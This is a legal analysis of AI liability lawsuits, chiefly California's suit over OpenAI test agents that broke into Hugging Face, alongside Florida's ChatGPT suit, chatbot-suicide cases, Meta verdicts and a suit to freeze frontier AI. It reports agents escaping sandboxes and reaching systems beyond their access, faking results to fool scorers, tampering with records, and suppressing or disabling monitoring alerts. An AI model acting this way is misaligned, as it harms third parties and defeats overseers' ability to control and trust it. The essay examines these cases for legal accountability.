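In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. He also accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies and putting growth ahead of safety.

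This is a clever way to present the case. Judges have seen many cases like one in which a company removed the safeguards from a hacking tool, ran it in an insecure test environment and failed to monitor it, whereas if a new kind of machine surprised everyone by rebelling, OpenAI is nearly as much a victim as Hugging Face. Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control," but he could win even if the court rejected that forecast entirely. An engineer could tell a jury what the on-call staff saw on June 27, even if the judge would exclude an expert on human extinction.

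Bonta's lawyers make their allegations "on information and belief," which means they think the allegations are true but do not claim to know firsthand. Some, such as the existence and rough scale of the attack, match what OpenAI has admitted and METR has found. Others, including the claim about the company's culture, so far have no support beyond the state's own assertion.

Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents." If OpenAI did tell investigators this, it is an admission, but the public has only the state's description of it. "Lost control" could cover anything from a takeover of another company's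 servers to an agent that briefly opened a forbidden web page. The complaint names some serious examples, including attacks on foreign government databases that hold health information. The state will have to show how many of the other incidents were comparable, and it says OpenAI has refused to provide the details.

The independent findings are milder than the state's account on one point. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes Bonta's allegation that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior." METR found agents tampering with the records of their own work, and at least 96 transcripts contained faked results. But in the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Bonta may have other incidents in mind. According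 to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

#### Deception under the UCL

The word "fraudulent" has an unusually broad meaning in the UCL. The state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public. It doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer believed the statement.

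Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. A judge would compare what the company had said with what it was doing. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run with tools, which would be powerful evidence if an earlier statement had implied full coverage. OpenAI would answer that it had always described its monitoring as focused on the greatest risks, or that its promises concerned products and not research. The result would depend on the exact wording of OpenAI's statements, and nobody would have to estimate the probability of a future catastrophe.

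That gives AI companies another reason to prefer vague commitments, because the more specifically a company describes its safeguards, the easier it is for a state to prove one was missing.

#### Public nuisance

The state also claims that OpenAI is a public nuisance. In California, a public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right shared by a whole community or a considerable number of people. The traditional examples are blocked roads and foul air, but courts have extended the idea to products. In 2017 the California Court of Appeal held three companies responsible for lead paint in older houses because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. The court required them to help pay for removing the hazard.

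Nuisance claims fit an ongoing danger because the usual remedy is abatement, an order to end the condition or pay to end it. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests threaten any computer connected to the internet, and that governments, businesses and members of the public should not have to bear the cost of defending themselves.

This part of his case looks weaker than the deception claim. The known intrusion injured one company badly and a few others slightly, and OpenAI will probably argue that a private company's right to keep intruders out of its servers is not a public right. The state's best answer is the number of incidents. More than 80 losses of control, some involving websites that the public relies on, look more like a continuing hazard to everybody than a wrong against Hugging Face alone. Nuisance law would then let the state act on a risk to millions of people without identifying who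 will be harmed next, which a private plaintiff with a small individual risk usually cannot do in federal court.

#### What the state wants

Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the return of improperly obtained money, and the surrender of profits from the violations.

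The penalties depend almost entirely on how a judge counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. But a judge can also count misleading statements. In 2022 the California Court of Appeal upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. OpenAI has far more than 240,000 users, so the deception claim could be much more expensive than the hacking claim. Profits would be harder to recover, because OpenAI never sold the research model that caused most of the damage.

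An injunction would probably matter most. Because the UCL provides for injunctions, the presumption from *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* would favor the state once a judge thought the state would probably prove a violation. OpenAI could then try to show that an order would cause it grave or irreparable harm, for instance by stopping tests it needs to make its models safe.

### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what happened, strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. He also said it had dealt constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to. Bonta calls the same dealings stonewalling and says his subpoenas produced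 mainly public material and redacted messages.

The claim that other companies have the problem is well supported. According to 北京商报, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three in which its models had got out and reached real systems because someone had misconfigured the network. Two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

This argument works less well as a legal defense. Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar one in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The argument also undermines OpenAI's position on foreseeability, because if every major lab already knew that agents misbehave in this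 way, OpenAI can hardly say that nobody could have expected it.

OpenAI's better defense is in its technical report. The company calls the intrusion "an outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. It says this was the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorization. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in another company's software, after OpenAI had repaired the ones it knew about. OpenAI was running the test to find out how dangerous its models were, as its critics want it to do. It also says the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions.

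A fair judge should take this seriously, because knowing that models cheat on tests is a long way from expecting 700 of them to organize an attack on another company. But the law usually requires only that a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not every step. By July 7, OpenAI's staff had seen agents with impossible tasks, agents communicating with one another and agents reaching the internet. The combination was less rare than "outlier scenario" suggests. METR's report estimates that 30 to 40% of the programs in ExploitGym could not be broken into in the intended way.

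The cost of the missing precaution also matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack on an outside company would do $20 million of damage. If OpenAI could have prevented it only by canceling two weeks of tests, at a cost of $3 million, Hand's formula would require this only if the chance of an attack was above 15%, and OpenAI could plausibly say it had no reason to think the chance was that high. But if someone could have prevented the attack by explaining the message board to the leaders of the response team and shutting it down, at a cost of $50,000, a chance above 0.25% would be enough. The state's case would therefore be stronger if it concentrated on the cheap precautions and showed that at least one of them would have worked.

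### Using OpenAI's own words

OpenAI's technical report will probably be the state's most useful document. Courts normally exclude hearsay, but the rule doesn't cover a party's own statements when its opponent offers them, so Bonta can show a judge the report's account of June 27 without first finding the on-call staff. METR's report doesn't qualify for this exception. The state would probably have to call METR's investigators as witnesses, and OpenAI could question them about the limits it had placed on their work.

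California's Evidence Code does not let a plaintiff use later precautions to prove that a defendant had been careless before, since companies might otherwise hesitate to fix things. This protects the safeguards OpenAI added after the intrusion, so its two pauses cannot be used to prove that it should have paused in June. No such rule protects a frank public explanation of what went wrong, and a company's lawyers will keep that in mind the next time engineers want to publish one. METR was aware of a similar problem. It admitted that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators had affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, though it stood by its conclusions.

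Both lawsuits were at an early stage in early December 2026. The state's case was less than three weeks old, and a California defendant normally has 30 days after being served to respond to a complaint. No judge or jury had weighed the state's evidence.

The pauses will also come up when a judge considers an injunction, which is meant to prevent future violations. A defendant can oppose one by showing that it has stopped the conduct and is unlikely to repeat it. OpenAI will point to the new monitoring, the stronger isolation and the money it has spent on both. The state can reply that an agent got onto the internet again on September 20, a month after OpenAI announced those improvements. OpenAI can answer that its staff knew about it within 20 minutes.

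## Internal warnings as evidence in suits over injuries to users

Five months before California sued over the Hugging Face attack, Florida sued OpenAI over harm to people who used ChatGPT and to people those users attacked. Several families have sued AI companies over the deaths of their children. Because the injuries have already happened, these plaintiffs don't have to forecast anything. They argue about what the company knew, what it could have done differently, what it told the public, and whether it caused the injury. A company's own documents can be excellent evidence of what it knew, but they often prove little about causation.

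### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on June 1, 2026, in state court in Highlands County. His *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims, four of them under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act.

Many of the internal warnings concern GPT-4o, the model used by Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. Florida alleges that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time, and that OpenAI then moved up the model's 2024 launch to beat Google by a day and cut months of safety testing to one week. One employee said the company planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch." Jan Leike, who led a team working on the control of future AI, emailed the board that OpenAI put products and revenue first, with "alignment and safety coming third." OpenAI had also acknowledged in a 2023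 technical report that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes.

The outside warnings include a test in which researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenagers. ChatGPT typically gave them a brief caution and then detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury. In another study, the psychiatrist Andrew Clark found that nine of the ten chatbots he tested supported a depressed teenager's wish to stay in her bedroom for a month. A sample that small is weak evidence about ChatGPT in particular. The Center's test is more useful in court because OpenAI's engineers can repeat it. Both studies came out in August 2025, so they can help show what OpenAI should have known after that, but not what it knew while Adam Raine was alive.

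An internal warning helps with each of Florida's claims in a different way.

| Claim | What Florida has to show | How an internal warning helps |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practice | A statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | OpenAI knew, or should have known, that it was misleading |
| Unfair practice | Substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs | OpenAI knew how serious the injury was |
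| Negligence | Careless design, testing or warnings that caused foreseeable harm | Staff foresaw the harm or proposed a precaution |
| Gross negligence | Conscious disregard for people's safety, which caused harm | Managers heard the warning and went ahead |
| Defective design | A product less safe than consumers expect, or with risks greater than its benefits, that caused harm | Engineers had a safer design available |
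| Failure to warn | A danger OpenAI knew or should have known about, no adequate warning, and resulting harm | Staff had identified the danger |
| Fraud | A knowingly false statement that people relied on to their cost | The speaker knew the truth |
| Public nuisance | Unreasonable harm to the community's health or safety | OpenAI knew the harm was continuing |

The deception claim is probably the easiest to prove. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and "willful" includes cases in which OpenAI should have known that its conduct was deceptive. Florida also alleges that OpenAI knew or should have known that its advertising statement that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" was false. Fraud is much harder to prove, because "should have known" is not enough for fraud in Florida and the state would also have to find people who relied on the statement.

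Uthmeier took most of the internal evidence from journalism, including The New Yorker's investigation of Altman. To prove it at trial, he will need the original documents or witnesses. Courts generally treat what an employee writes about his job while he still has it as the company's own statement. That rule would help Uthmeier use Leike's email, but probably not the criticism Leike posted publicly after resigning.

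OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back in September, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). On September 28 Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, he wants the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails from a third party. The injuries in the complaint support the restriction on minors, but for the restriction on new models he can cite incidents such as the Hugging Face intrusion, which injured no ChatGPT user and which Walker and Lotz describe in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (2026). No ruling on the motion had become public by early December.

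### The Raine and Garcia suits

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI's own moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the conversations continued. These flags are much more specific evidence than Leike's email because they concern the person who died. OpenAI can answer that a flag does not mean any employee knew about him, though the parents can reply that the company built the software to find users like him.

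The parents later alleged that OpenAI had once instructed its models to refuse to discuss self-harm, and in 2024 told them to stay in the conversation instead. If that is true, the family can point to OpenAI's own earlier instruction as a safer design. The company could argue that refusing to talk to a suicidal person is not safer, and a jury would need to hear from clinicians on that.

In its answer to the suit, OpenAI said that Adam had serious risk factors before he used ChatGPT, that he broke its terms of use, and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General was still citing the family's allegations rather than court findings. No verdict or settlement appears to have followed by early December.

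Megan Garcia's suit got further. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14 in February 2024, after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to fictional characters. She sued the company, its founders and Google, which had close ties to it. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that one founder, Noam Shazeer, had bragged that the service was designed to "replace your mom." A company that sets out to create that kind of attachment will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a teenager forming one.

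In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed but dismissed a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She treated the chatbot as a product for the claims about its design, which allowed Garcia to use product liability law. The companies had argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, but Conway wrote that they "fail to articulate" why words strung together by a language model are speech, according to Futurism. She also allowed a claim that Google had aided Character.AI. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and Garcia had alleged that Google refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot because of safety concerns.

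Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, without disclosing the terms. So no jury weighed the evidence, and Conway's ruling remains one trial judge's decision at an early stage. OpenAI is now contesting the same point in Florida. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, partly by arguing that ChatGPT is not a product.

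### What juries did with Meta's internal studies

Two juries ruled against Meta a day apart in March 2026, in cases about harm to young users of its social media platforms. Both cases show how jurors respond when a company's own research appears to contradict its public assurances, though neither concerned a chatbot.

In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. A federal law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and endless feeds. Jurors heard about Project MYST, a Meta survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents. It found that parental supervision had little connection to how well teenagers controlled their use, which undermined the idea that parental controls would solve the problem. Jurors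 also heard that Meta had consulted 18 experts about filters imitating cosmetic surgery, and that Mark Zuckerberg lifted a temporary ban on the filters despite their concerns. This was evidence that Meta knew of the risk and could have taken a precaution by keeping the ban.

The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming Kaley. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports. The judge refused to order a new trial. Meta filed its appeal in July. *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (So, 2026) reports that YouTube is also challenging the verdict.

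The other case was a suit by the state of New Mexico. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026) reports that, after a trial of nearly seven weeks, jurors found that Meta knew it was damaging young users' mental health and had hidden information about the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms. The Week's *New Mexico jury finds Meta liable for child harm* reports that the jurors had seen internal documents and heard from former employees. One was Arturo Béjar, an engineer who had worked on surveys asking Instagram users about unwanted sexual advances and other bad experiences.

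The New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties. The state's lawyers had asked for at least $2 billion, and the law allows up to $5,000 for each willful violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta ordered to pay $375 million for harming children*. At that maximum, $375 million would be the penalty for 75,000 violations. Meta said it would appeal.

In August a New Mexico judge ruled that Meta had contributed to the state's youth mental health crisis and ordered it to pay another $567 million for treatment and prevention, as ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports. Meta must also change how its platforms work, according to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*.

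New Mexico's penalties were more than 60 times Kaley's award, partly because the state had less to prove about each child. Kaley had to connect the platforms to her own illness, while the state could collect a penalty for each violation of its consumer protection law. The Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) compares the combined $942 million with Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion, a rate at which Meta earned that much in about six days. The thousands of similar suits still pending are a bigger financial threat to Meta.

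### Proving that the product caused the injury

A document showing that a company knew of a risk does not prove that the risk caused a particular injury. Meta mainly argued in Los Angeles that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app." In California, a substantial factor in causing harm need not be the only or main cause, but it must be more than trivial, and it usually does not count if the same harm would have happened anyway.

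Statistics alone often cannot settle that for one person. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 out of every 100,000 teenagers who don't use a chatbot suffer a certain injury each year, compared with 30 out of every 100,000 otherwise similar teenagers who do. The chatbot accounts for 10 of those 30 injuries, so the chance that it caused any one of them is about one in three. If R is the users' risk divided by the nonusers' risk, the chance is

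(R − 1) / R,

which is above 50% only when R is more than 2. Here R is 1.5. The company could be responsible for 10 injuries and still win all 30 lawsuits, if the plaintiffs had no other evidence.

Chatbot cases usually have evidence besides internal warnings, because the company has a record of every message. A jury can read what the user wrote, what the chatbot answered and what happened next. Few plaintiffs in product cases have had evidence this detailed, but the record may also help the company if it shows that the chatbot advised the user to get help or that the user was in distress before starting to use it.

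The warning also has to be about the kind of harm the user suffered. According to the Florida Attorney General, OpenAI "squeezed" the testing of GPT-4o by the team responsible for evaluating catastrophic risks. At the time these included cyberattacks, biological weapons and models acting on their own. A few more months of those tests might have found nothing about how the model talked to a suicidal teenager. Florida also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become too supportive and disingenuous, but the admission concerned an update from April 25, 2025, two weeks after Adam Raine died. Florida would need other evidence of how the model behaved while Raine was using it.

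When another person commits the violence, the company can argue that the crime was the real cause. Internal warnings are more useful here, because a third party's crime generally does not excuse a defendant who should have foreseen it. OpenAI's admission about GPT-4 and advice on crimes could help the Florida State plaintiffs show that the violence was foreseeable. They would still need to show that ChatGPT's answers made a difference, and OpenAI will argue that ChatGPT gave the gunman factual information he could have found elsewhere.

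The same difficulty arises even when the warning is about one dangerous person. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February. Staff had debated whether to tell the police, and the company decided not to. This is strong evidence that OpenAI had a warning and could easily have taken a precaution, but OpenAI's records cannot show whether a call to the police would have prevented the shooting.

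Internal experiments can be evidence of causation as well as knowledge. Court filings in a separate federal case against Meta describe Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it ended the study because the method was flawed. A study like this still supports a causal claim much better than a survey does. Florida cites a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, in which people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led them to use it more.

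### If nobody has been injured yet

In its design claim, Florida argues that OpenAI and Altman themselves believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that this danger outweighs ChatGPT's benefits. This argument is one of the weakest parts of the complaint. A plaintiff who seeks damages for a defective design must show that the defect caused the injury, and the risk of extinction has not injured anyone in Florida. A judge might well exclude the subject of extinction, as the judge in Elon Musk's trial against OpenAI did.

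Causation might be easier to prove after some catastrophes than after a suicide. Depression has many causes, but OpenAI's logs show in detail how its agents got into Hugging Face. If agents broke into a hospital network in the same way and patients died, plaintiffs could probably trace the deaths to the company without population statistics. If a terrorist used a chatbot's advice to make a weapon, plaintiffs would face the same arguments about third parties and available information as the Florida State plaintiffs. In either case, plaintiffs could not sue for those injuries until people had been hurt.

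Suits over smaller injuries can help before then, because they let plaintiffs demand documents in discovery. If Florida's case gets that far, the state could ask for OpenAI's records of the GPT-4o launch, including the tests for catastrophic risks and any objections from staff. Those records might do little to explain Adam Raine's death, but they could be very useful to a regulator or to directors deciding whether to trust the company's safety process. However, judges often keep such material confidential, and a settlement could end the case before outsiders see it.

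A state can prove deception without proving how dangerous a model is, as in California's suit, so deception is the easiest claim to apply to a catastrophe that has not happened. If a company told the public that it had completed its tests for dangerous abilities, and internal messages showed that it had skipped them, a state attorney general could seek penalties before anyone was injured. Some lawyers will respond by advising their clients to put fewer warnings in writing.

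## Asking a court to stop a technology before the catastrophe

A deception suit can punish an AI company before a catastrophe, but only for what it told the public. People who think a technology could kill everyone want a court to stop the technology itself. In 2008, two men sued in Hawaii to keep a particle accelerator from starting because they thought it might destroy the Earth. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued in San Francisco to stop five companies from building more capable AI.

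### The Large Hadron Collider

Physicists at CERN, a European laboratory on the border between France and Switzerland, use its Large Hadron Collider to smash particles together at almost the speed of light. Critics feared that a collision would make a microscopic black hole, an object so dense that nothing can escape once it gets too close. If the black hole lasted, it might settle inside the Earth and gradually swallow the planet.

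*The Black Hole Case*, a 2009 law review article by Eric Johnson, traces how physicists answered this fear. In 1999, a panel reviewing a less powerful American collider wrote that a machine powerful enough to pose this danger was "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Two years later, other physicists calculated that if space has hidden extra dimensions, the CERN machine might make a black hole every second. A CERN panel accepted that possibility in 2003 but said the black holes would evaporate almost at once, through radiation that Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974. Nobody had observed this radiation. In 2004 William Unruh, whose work had helped convince physicists that it exists, co-wrote a paper calling the matter "an open question," though he later said physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

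By 2008 CERN was relying mainly on cosmic rays to argue that its collider was safe. These particles from space have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, some of them hard enough to make anything the collider could make, and the Earth is still here. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the planet, whereas the collider's beams meet head-on, so a black hole made there could be almost standing still. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs, burned-out stars that can be dense enough to stop a fast-moving black hole. They found eight whose survival indicated that the collider was safe.

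A Swiss court dismissed one suit against CERN because a treaty makes the laboratory immune there. In Hawaii, Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, and Luis Sancho sued the U.S. Department of Energy without a lawyer. They argued that the government had helped pay for CERN's collider and so had to study its environmental effects first. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, because the government's part in the project was too small for the environmental statute to apply. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists," but suggested it belonged in the political process.

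Wagner lost his appeal in August 2010, after the collider had been running for months at up to half its planned energy. The appeals court found no "credible threat of harm," as Zyga reported in *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (2010). It said "speculative fear of future harm" did not give Wagner standing. It also said the United States was only an observer at CERN and did not control the collider, so an environmental study by the government would not have prevented the Earth's destruction.

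An AI company could quote the line about speculative fear, but the ruling was only five paragraphs long, and no judge had heard experts from either side. Wagner would also have lost even with excellent evidence of danger, because he sued the Department of Energy, and an order against it could not have switched the machine off.

### Judging the safety review instead of the physics

Johnson asked what a judge should do if a case like Wagner's got past these obstacles. American judges rarely forbid something only because it is unsafe, but they can. In *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway* (1946), a railroad in the Kentucky mountains wanted to stop a mine from removing the pillars of coal that held up the ground. Half the experts said this would endanger the line, and half said it would not. The trial judge refused an injunction because a landslide would kill someone only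 if it came down at exactly the wrong moment. The federal appeals court reversed, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds."

Nobody can apply that literally, because almost everything people do carries some risk of death, and the Supreme Court has since required federal plaintiffs to show that harm is likely. The case is still a useful precedent for acting when experts are evenly split and the worst outcome is fatal. But everyone in that case understood how landslides work, whereas the disagreement in the collider case was about whether extra dimensions exist and what happens to a black hole far smaller than an atom.

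A judge can't redo those calculations and would normally rely on experts. Johnson objects that every available expert had a personal stake in the answer. Nearly 9,000 physicists, about half of those in the field by CERN's count, worked on its experiments. They also remembered that Congress had canceled a larger collider in Texas in 1993, after spending $2 billion, and that many of their colleagues had lost their jobs. Johnson thinks this taught them to stick together. The few scientists who thought the collider might be dangerous came from other specialties, and their fear of dying gave them a personal stake too.

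Learned Hand's formula does not help much either. If the possible loss is everyone on Earth, almost any probability above zero justifies canceling a physics experiment, so the result depends entirely on a number nobody can measure.

Johnson proposed that courts instead examine how scientists produced the assurance of safety. Judges would consider whether the underlying theory might be defective, whether the scientific work might contain mistakes, and whether the people responsible had been credulous, neglectful, biased, or influenced from outside. A judge can investigate most of this without knowing any physics.

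Johnson drew on the collider's history. Physicists had changed their main argument for its safety twice in nine years and had been equally confident each time. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever." CERN's safety group, relying on their paper, wrote that the black holes presented "no conceivable danger," and a CERN committee then described the work as "excluding any possibility" of danger. The claim grew stronger at each step without any new evidence. All five members of the safety group came from CERN's theory division. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist who worked for the German government, published two objections to the white dwarf argument. Giddings and Mangano replied to one within three weeks but had not answered the other when Johnson wrote.

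None of this shows that the collider was dangerous, but it is a good reason to put less trust in the assurance. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), used the collider to explain how much difference that can make. If s is the probability that a safety argument is sound, then

total risk = s × (risk if it is sound) + (1 − s) × (risk if it is flawed).

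Suppose a review puts the risk that a technology will kill everyone at one in a billion. Suppose there is also a one in 1,000 chance that the review contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be one in 10,000. The possibility of a mistake then contributes a risk of one in 10 million, which is 100 times the review's figure. With about 6.7 billion people alive in 2008, the two risks together give an expected loss of nearly 680 lives.

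One objection is that this would let plaintiffs stop research with any frightening theory. I made up the one-in-10,000 figure above, and a plaintiff could make up a larger one.

Johnson's tests give some protection against wild theories, because they are about the quality of the safety review, and a careful review by outsiders should defeat such a theory. But a court applying them could still hold ordinary features of science against the scientists. In a small field everyone's career depends on the big experiments, and good researchers are supposed to replace weak arguments with better ones.

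The proposal seems workable only with two limits. First, the plaintiff should have to describe a specific disaster scenario that informed critics have not refuted, and identify a defect in the review that bears on that scenario. Second, the usual remedy should be a delay for an independent review, not a ban. A delay would have had roughly the same effect as the electrical fault that damaged the Large Hadron Collider in September 2008 and put off its first collisions by more than a year. Physicists still discovered the Higgs boson there in 2012, a discovery that a permanent injunction would have prevented.

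### The suit to freeze frontier AI

Johnson listed "artificially intelligent machines" among the technologies that might lead to a real doomsday case in court. Seventeen years later, on November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and a lawyer from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which had already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion.

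The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or far exceeds human abilities
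- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The nonprofits want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on the day of the suit. The other would bar them from using AI to autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems. Existing products could apparently stay on the market.

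Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world." Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has compared developing AI to "summoning the demon." The complaint also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity," and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

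The rest of the evidence consists of past incidents. Besides the Hugging Face intrusion, the nonprofits say that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database without authorization, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data.

### How the AI case differs from the collider case

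Wagner was an outsider whom CERN's physicists could dismiss, and one of them called the collider's critics "nuts." AI companies cannot easily say that about their own chief executives. People usually believe a warning more readily when it comes from someone who would lose money if others acted on it. But executives may have other motives, since warning of enormous danger also suggests that their product is enormously powerful.

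No collider had ever made a black hole, so Wagner had no smaller accident to point to. The nonprofits have several, which are good evidence that developers sometimes lose control of their agents. They are much weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction, because getting around a paywall is far easier than killing everyone. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) similarly argues that the nonprofits treat an incomplete understanding of AI systems as an inability to control them, even though people safely use aircraft and medicines that nobody can predict perfectly.

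Particle physicists all agreed that the collider was safe, while AI researchers disagree openly about catastrophic risk. Their disagreement makes it harder for a judge to treat the fear as a fringe theory, but it also makes the risk harder for the nonprofits to prove, and they have the burden of proof. *Harris Stanley* would help them, because the railroad won that case even though its experts and the mine's were evenly divided.

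The AI order would cost far more than stopping the collider, which would have idled a laboratory with an annual budget of about $900 million. EconoTimes reported that when the nonprofits sued, Anthropic alone was planning to sell up to $64 billion of stock the following week. Much of that stock's value depended on future models. The order would also hurt patients and scientists who might benefit from better AI.

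The order would also be hard to enforce. Judges punish people for disobeying an injunction, so they generally insist that it be clear enough to follow. A new model might be better at mathematics and worse at hacking, and a judge would have to decide whether it was "more capable." Fixing a safety problem can make a model more useful, which might violate the order. To apply the ban on AI-directed research, the judge would have to distinguish an AI system that writes code for a researcher from one that decides what to try next.

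Johnson's method fits an AI case better than the one he designed it for. A judge could ask who conducted an AI company's safety review, what they were not allowed to see, and whether the company's conclusion went further than the reviewers' did. Some answers are already public, such as METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey and OpenAI's account of how its on-call staff let a test continue after the June alert. Such evidence would be a much stronger basis for ordering independent reviews than for ordering a freeze.

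### What an executive's forecast proves

The nonprofits can probably use many of these remarks as the companies' own statements, but only those made on a company's behalf. Altman made his remark about the end of the world months before OpenAI existed. Musk compared AI to a demon in 2014, more than a decade before SpaceX had an AI division. Amodei's estimate may count against Anthropic, but it is not an admission by Google or Meta.

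Even against Anthropic, the 25% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Amodei did not publish a method, and he was talking about the future of AI in general. "Really, really badly" could include outcomes much less severe than extinction. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) notes that he also put the chance that things go well at 75%. An outside expert who offered the same number with no more explanation would have trouble getting it before a jury.

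A court considering an injunction needs to know how much the order would reduce the risk. Suppose a judge accepted 25% as the chance of a catastrophe without the order, and thought it would be 22% with the order because other developers would continue. The benefit would be three percentage points, which is still enormous if a catastrophe means billions of deaths. But if the order let less careful developers take the lead, the risk might rise above 25%. The judge could not tell from Amodei's estimate which outcome is more likely.

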